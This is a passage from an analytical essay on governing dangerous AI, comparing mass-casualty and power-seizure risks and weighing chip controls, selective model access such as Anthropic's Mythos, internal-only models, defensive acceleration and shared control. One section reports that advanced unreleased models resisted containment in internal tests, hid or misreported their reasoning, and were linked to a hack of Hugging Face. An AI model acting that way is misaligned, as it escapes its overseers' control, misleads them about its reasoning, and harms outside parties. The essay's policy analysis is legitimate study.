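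That condition probably holds for biological weapons, because a plague does terrible damage whoever releases it, and the other holders might have no vaccine ready for months. It probably fails for seizing power. If one of 500 equally powerful companies tried to take over a country, it would fail, whereas a sole holder might succeed and stay in power for decades. The 1% chance would also change, since people are more tempted to seize power when they expect no resistance. The calculation therefore gives different answers for the two threats, and AI developers cannot easily build a model that helps with one and not the other.

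### Controlling chips, weights and uses

Hendrycks and colleagues look for a middle course, relying on the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers and proposing separate controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. The table's last column is an inference about who would gain power from each control.

| What governments control | Proposed measures | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
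| Chips | Licences for sales, inspections, chips that report their location and need regular permission to run | Whoever grants the permission |
| Model weights | Staff vetting, better security, a ban on publishing the most dangerous models | The few organisations that keep the best models |
| Dangerous uses | Filters, identity checks on customers, government tests | Whoever decides which customers are legitimate |

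Chips are the easiest of these to control because few companies can make advanced ones. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and buyers would have to report if they resold or moved them. Inspectors would visit data centres, and sealed cameras would show whether the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its rough location by timing signals from several known places, so it could shut down if smugglers took it to the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate, since no government wants terrorists to have such technology. They cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

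They want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who would leak them on principle, but do not expect companies to keep out a superpower's spies. Trying to keep those spies out would take years and drive away foreign researchers. In their view, publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be much worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing models as capable as an expert virologist.

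The plan would centralise power less than Bostrom's, because it monitors chips and customers instead of everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that AI developers should need a government licence, as nuclear plants do. They would rather make developers partly liable if someone uses their AI to cause great harm, and leave the decision to courts. But only a rich company could afford to risk a lawsuit over a pandemic, so strict liability might still leave the industry to a few large firms.

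Control over who may run a chip is the most worrying of the new powers. A government that could disable a terrorist's data centre could also disable one used by a newspaper or an opposition party. An American agency that licensed chips worldwide would have similar power over foreign governments.

Restrictions also tend to become more intrusive as AI gets cheaper. If it costs $1 billion to train a dangerous model now and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, the same model will cost about $4 million in five years and $17,000 in ten. Over that decade, the authorities would have to expand their monitoring from a handful of companies to anybody who could spend $17,000, which is close to the surveillance that Bostrom describes. Chip controls and filters are therefore most useful for gaining time to build defences.

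### Who may use Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models show how selective access works in practice. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic wanted to give the industry time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to large companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was about to admit some 150 more organisations.

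Anthropic chose the users until 12 June, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the meantime it gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their details with the authorities.

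Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, points out that the administration did not explain publicly how it selected the approved organisations. None of these reports suggests that it favoured political allies. But without published criteria, a company left off the list could not tell whether it had failed a security check or displeased an official. It had some reason to suspect the latter, because the administration was then in court defending its blacklisting of Anthropic, which a judge later found to be a punishment for speaking out.

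Approved users also gained an advantage over everyone else. A large American bank could find holes in its software before criminals did, while a small bank or a foreign hospital had to wait. This may have been the right order, since more people depend on the large bank, but a few officials and executives decided whose systems would be secured first.

Anthropic has since found a narrower way to restrict access. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted version. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so ordinary scientists lose very little. Approved users mostly gain exclusive help with hacking and some biology. This is much better for the public than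 withholding the whole model, though hacking is one of the abilities that someone planning a coup would most want to keep from others.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some staff at two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are considering a much broader restriction. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

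These employees are more afraid of the AI itself than of the customers. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or misreported it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

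Internal use would also create exclusive access on a large scale, even if nobody intended it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. If a company used AI that far ahead of everyone else's to gain power, outsiders would struggle to find out, because they would not know what the model could do. Some employees already fear that executives will put profit before safety.

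One proposal is to keep the strongest AI inside the top companies but sell products based on it for business, science and mathematics. More people would benefit, but the companies would still decide which questions the AI answered for outsiders, without limiting their own use. Cotra's rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would remove this advantage, but it would also require them to sell models their own staff consider dangerous.

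A company could avoid this choice by keeping a model unreleased but giving legislators, courts and independent inspectors supervised access, so that they could see what it can do and check how the company uses it. Stopping the training of new models, as some employees want, would avoid the problem altogether, but only if every leading developer stopped. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on. By September, Mills reports, Anthropic's alignment lead was quoting an essay in which he discussed pacing the frontier.

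### Wide access with stronger defences

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed putting less effort into deciding who may have powerful technology and more into speeding up the kinds that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin prefers defences that people can use without a central authority's permission, because when attack is easy, frightened people look for a strong ruler to protect them. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves.

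If this worked, it would undermine the starting premise of Bostrom's argument. A person who released a virus into a city with clean indoor air and a vaccine ready within days could do only limited damage, so the police would have less reason to watch everybody.

Amodei supports several such defences, including ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. He also suggests that governments promise in advance to buy protective equipment at an agreed price in an emergency, so that manufacturers have a reason to stockpile it. But he expects limited results in biology, where a disease can spread faster than people respond. An attacker could also release two diseases for little more than the cost of one, and defenders would have to be ready for both.

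Buterin's approach works much better against software attacks than biological ones. Project Glasswing showed that defenders with good AI can find thousands of software flaws, and they can send a fix to millions of computers in a day if those computers update automatically. Fitting air filters in every school and office to reduce the spread of disease would take years. The approach therefore offers the least protection against biological attacks, where a single attack could kill the most people.

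### Releasing models after a delay

Delaying the spread of dangerous AI abilities gives defenders time to catch up. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between such an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to almost everyone. Society can prepare during this period, and restrictions are acceptable because they are temporary.

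In the case of Mythos, defenders had a buffer of just under seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable model that anyone could download. That would be plenty of time to repair one important program, but it is not much for a government with thousands of old systems and few technicians. The PHP maintainers left one of their flaws unrepaired for much longer, about two years.

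Repeated delays can also create a permanent advantage. If a company withholds every new model for six months, the public eventually gets each one, but the company and its chosen partners are always six months ahead. At today's pace that lead gives them better tools, but it could become overwhelming if AI began to speed up its own development.

A published end date would help, as would requiring an outside body to approve any extension. The company would then have to show that defenders needed more time. The body would sometimes be wrong, and if it approved a release too early, nobody could undo it once the weights were public.

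### A few models under divided control

Rose Hadshar, who has warned that people could lose power gradually even while elections continue, discussed with a critic online whether to restrict powerful AI or distribute it. The critic argued that very capable AI would make it cheap to design weapons against which no defence exists. Somebody would therefore have to stop most people from getting unrestricted AI, and would need overwhelming power to do it. The critic concluded that it would be better to have a few AI systems and share political control over them than to distribute the systems themselves.

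Hadshar agreed that some concentration of power was probably necessary, perhaps a lot, though she was very unsure. She asked how the public could share control of so few systems. She also raised the possibility of spreading AI widely while building up defences, but she thought this would not work if some groups had much better AI than others.

The critic replied that the defences would have to work against every cheap weapon that AI could design. Deterrence could not be relied on to stop the weapons that got through, because it works best among a few governments and gets harder as more people acquire the weapons. Even if perfect defences were possible, they would take time to install, and until then only a few could have the AI. This last point is difficult to answer, since nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. But it supports only a temporary restriction, and only on models that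 can design such weapons.

The critic suggested sharing control by having Congress vote on the AI's priorities or having the AI consult digital stand-ins for all the voters. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose that a citizens' assembly vote on moral and political questions and that developers train AI to follow its preferences. All of these schemes need somebody to check that the engineers carry out the decisions. A legislature that can't inspect the model has to trust the company or the president who runs it. The critic recognised this and thought that the greatest risk of a coup would come early in a project, when its leaders know far more than legislators do.

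In 2025 Buterin suggested building divided control into the hardware, so that large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission each week. He meant it as an emergency measure that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. A signature would apply to every chip in the world or to none, so the signatories could not use it to shut down a particular enemy. Unlike Buterin's design, the licences that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could stop a single smuggler, but this also means they could be used against a single opponent.

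Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under shared control. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international authority control of nuclear technology, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. Inspections and treaties later helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, without a world government or universal surveillance. This left a few countries with a great deal of power over the rest. It was also possible only because bombs, unlike downloaded AI models, need scarce materials.

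### Which threat is graver?

Amodei thinks we should worry about people using AI to seize power "likely substantially more" than about small groups using it for destruction. He explains that someone who wants to seize power has to overcome everybody else, so the danger comes from those who are already strongest. Destruction takes much less power when attack is easier than defence, so that danger comes from large numbers of small groups. This explains whom to fear, but not why one threat is worse than the other. His stronger reason for worrying more about the seizure of power is that a dictator who no longer needed human helpers could be crueller than any in the past, and might rule the whole world.

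History supports him. The famine that killed a third of Huaidian commune was part of a national disaster in which government policy probably killed around 30 million Chinese people, while the deadliest terrorist attack killed nearly 3,000. But neither the government nor the terrorists had an easy way to start a pandemic, so the comparison may be a poor guide to what small groups could do with much better AI.

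Hadshar's critic takes the opposite view, arguing that uncontrolled proliferation could kill most people, whereas even one person with absolute power would probably let everyone live well. In the critic's view, advanced AI would make this so cheap that it would take only a little kindness. The generous benefits in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates offer some support for this. But rulers have often been cruel for reasons other than cost. China spent heavily on interning Uyghurs, though leaving them alone would have been cheaper. A ruler whom nobody could remove might also grow paranoid, or leave power to someone worse.

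Other writers make more limited comparisons. Bostrom argues that even people who strongly distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He does not say the world has reached that point. Hendrycks and colleagues fear the publication of weapons-capable models more than their theft by a superpower, but they also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

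Amodei recognises that his remedies conflict. He warns that overreacting to AI terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Yet he wants the United States and its democratic allies to get far enough ahead in AI to contain autocracies, which would concentrate power in a few governments. He compares these governments to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. To reduce this risk, he would ban them from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and ensure that no small group could operate a drone army alone.

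The disagreement depends partly on which disaster people could recover from. The Black Death killed a far larger share of Europe's population than any dictator has, and most European states survived it. Nazi rule lasted 12 years and ended when foreign armies conquered Germany. Communist rule in the Soviet Union lasted 74 years, and when hardliners tried to save it in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government with no strong rivals abroad and no need for human soldiers would be unlikely to fall in either of these ways.
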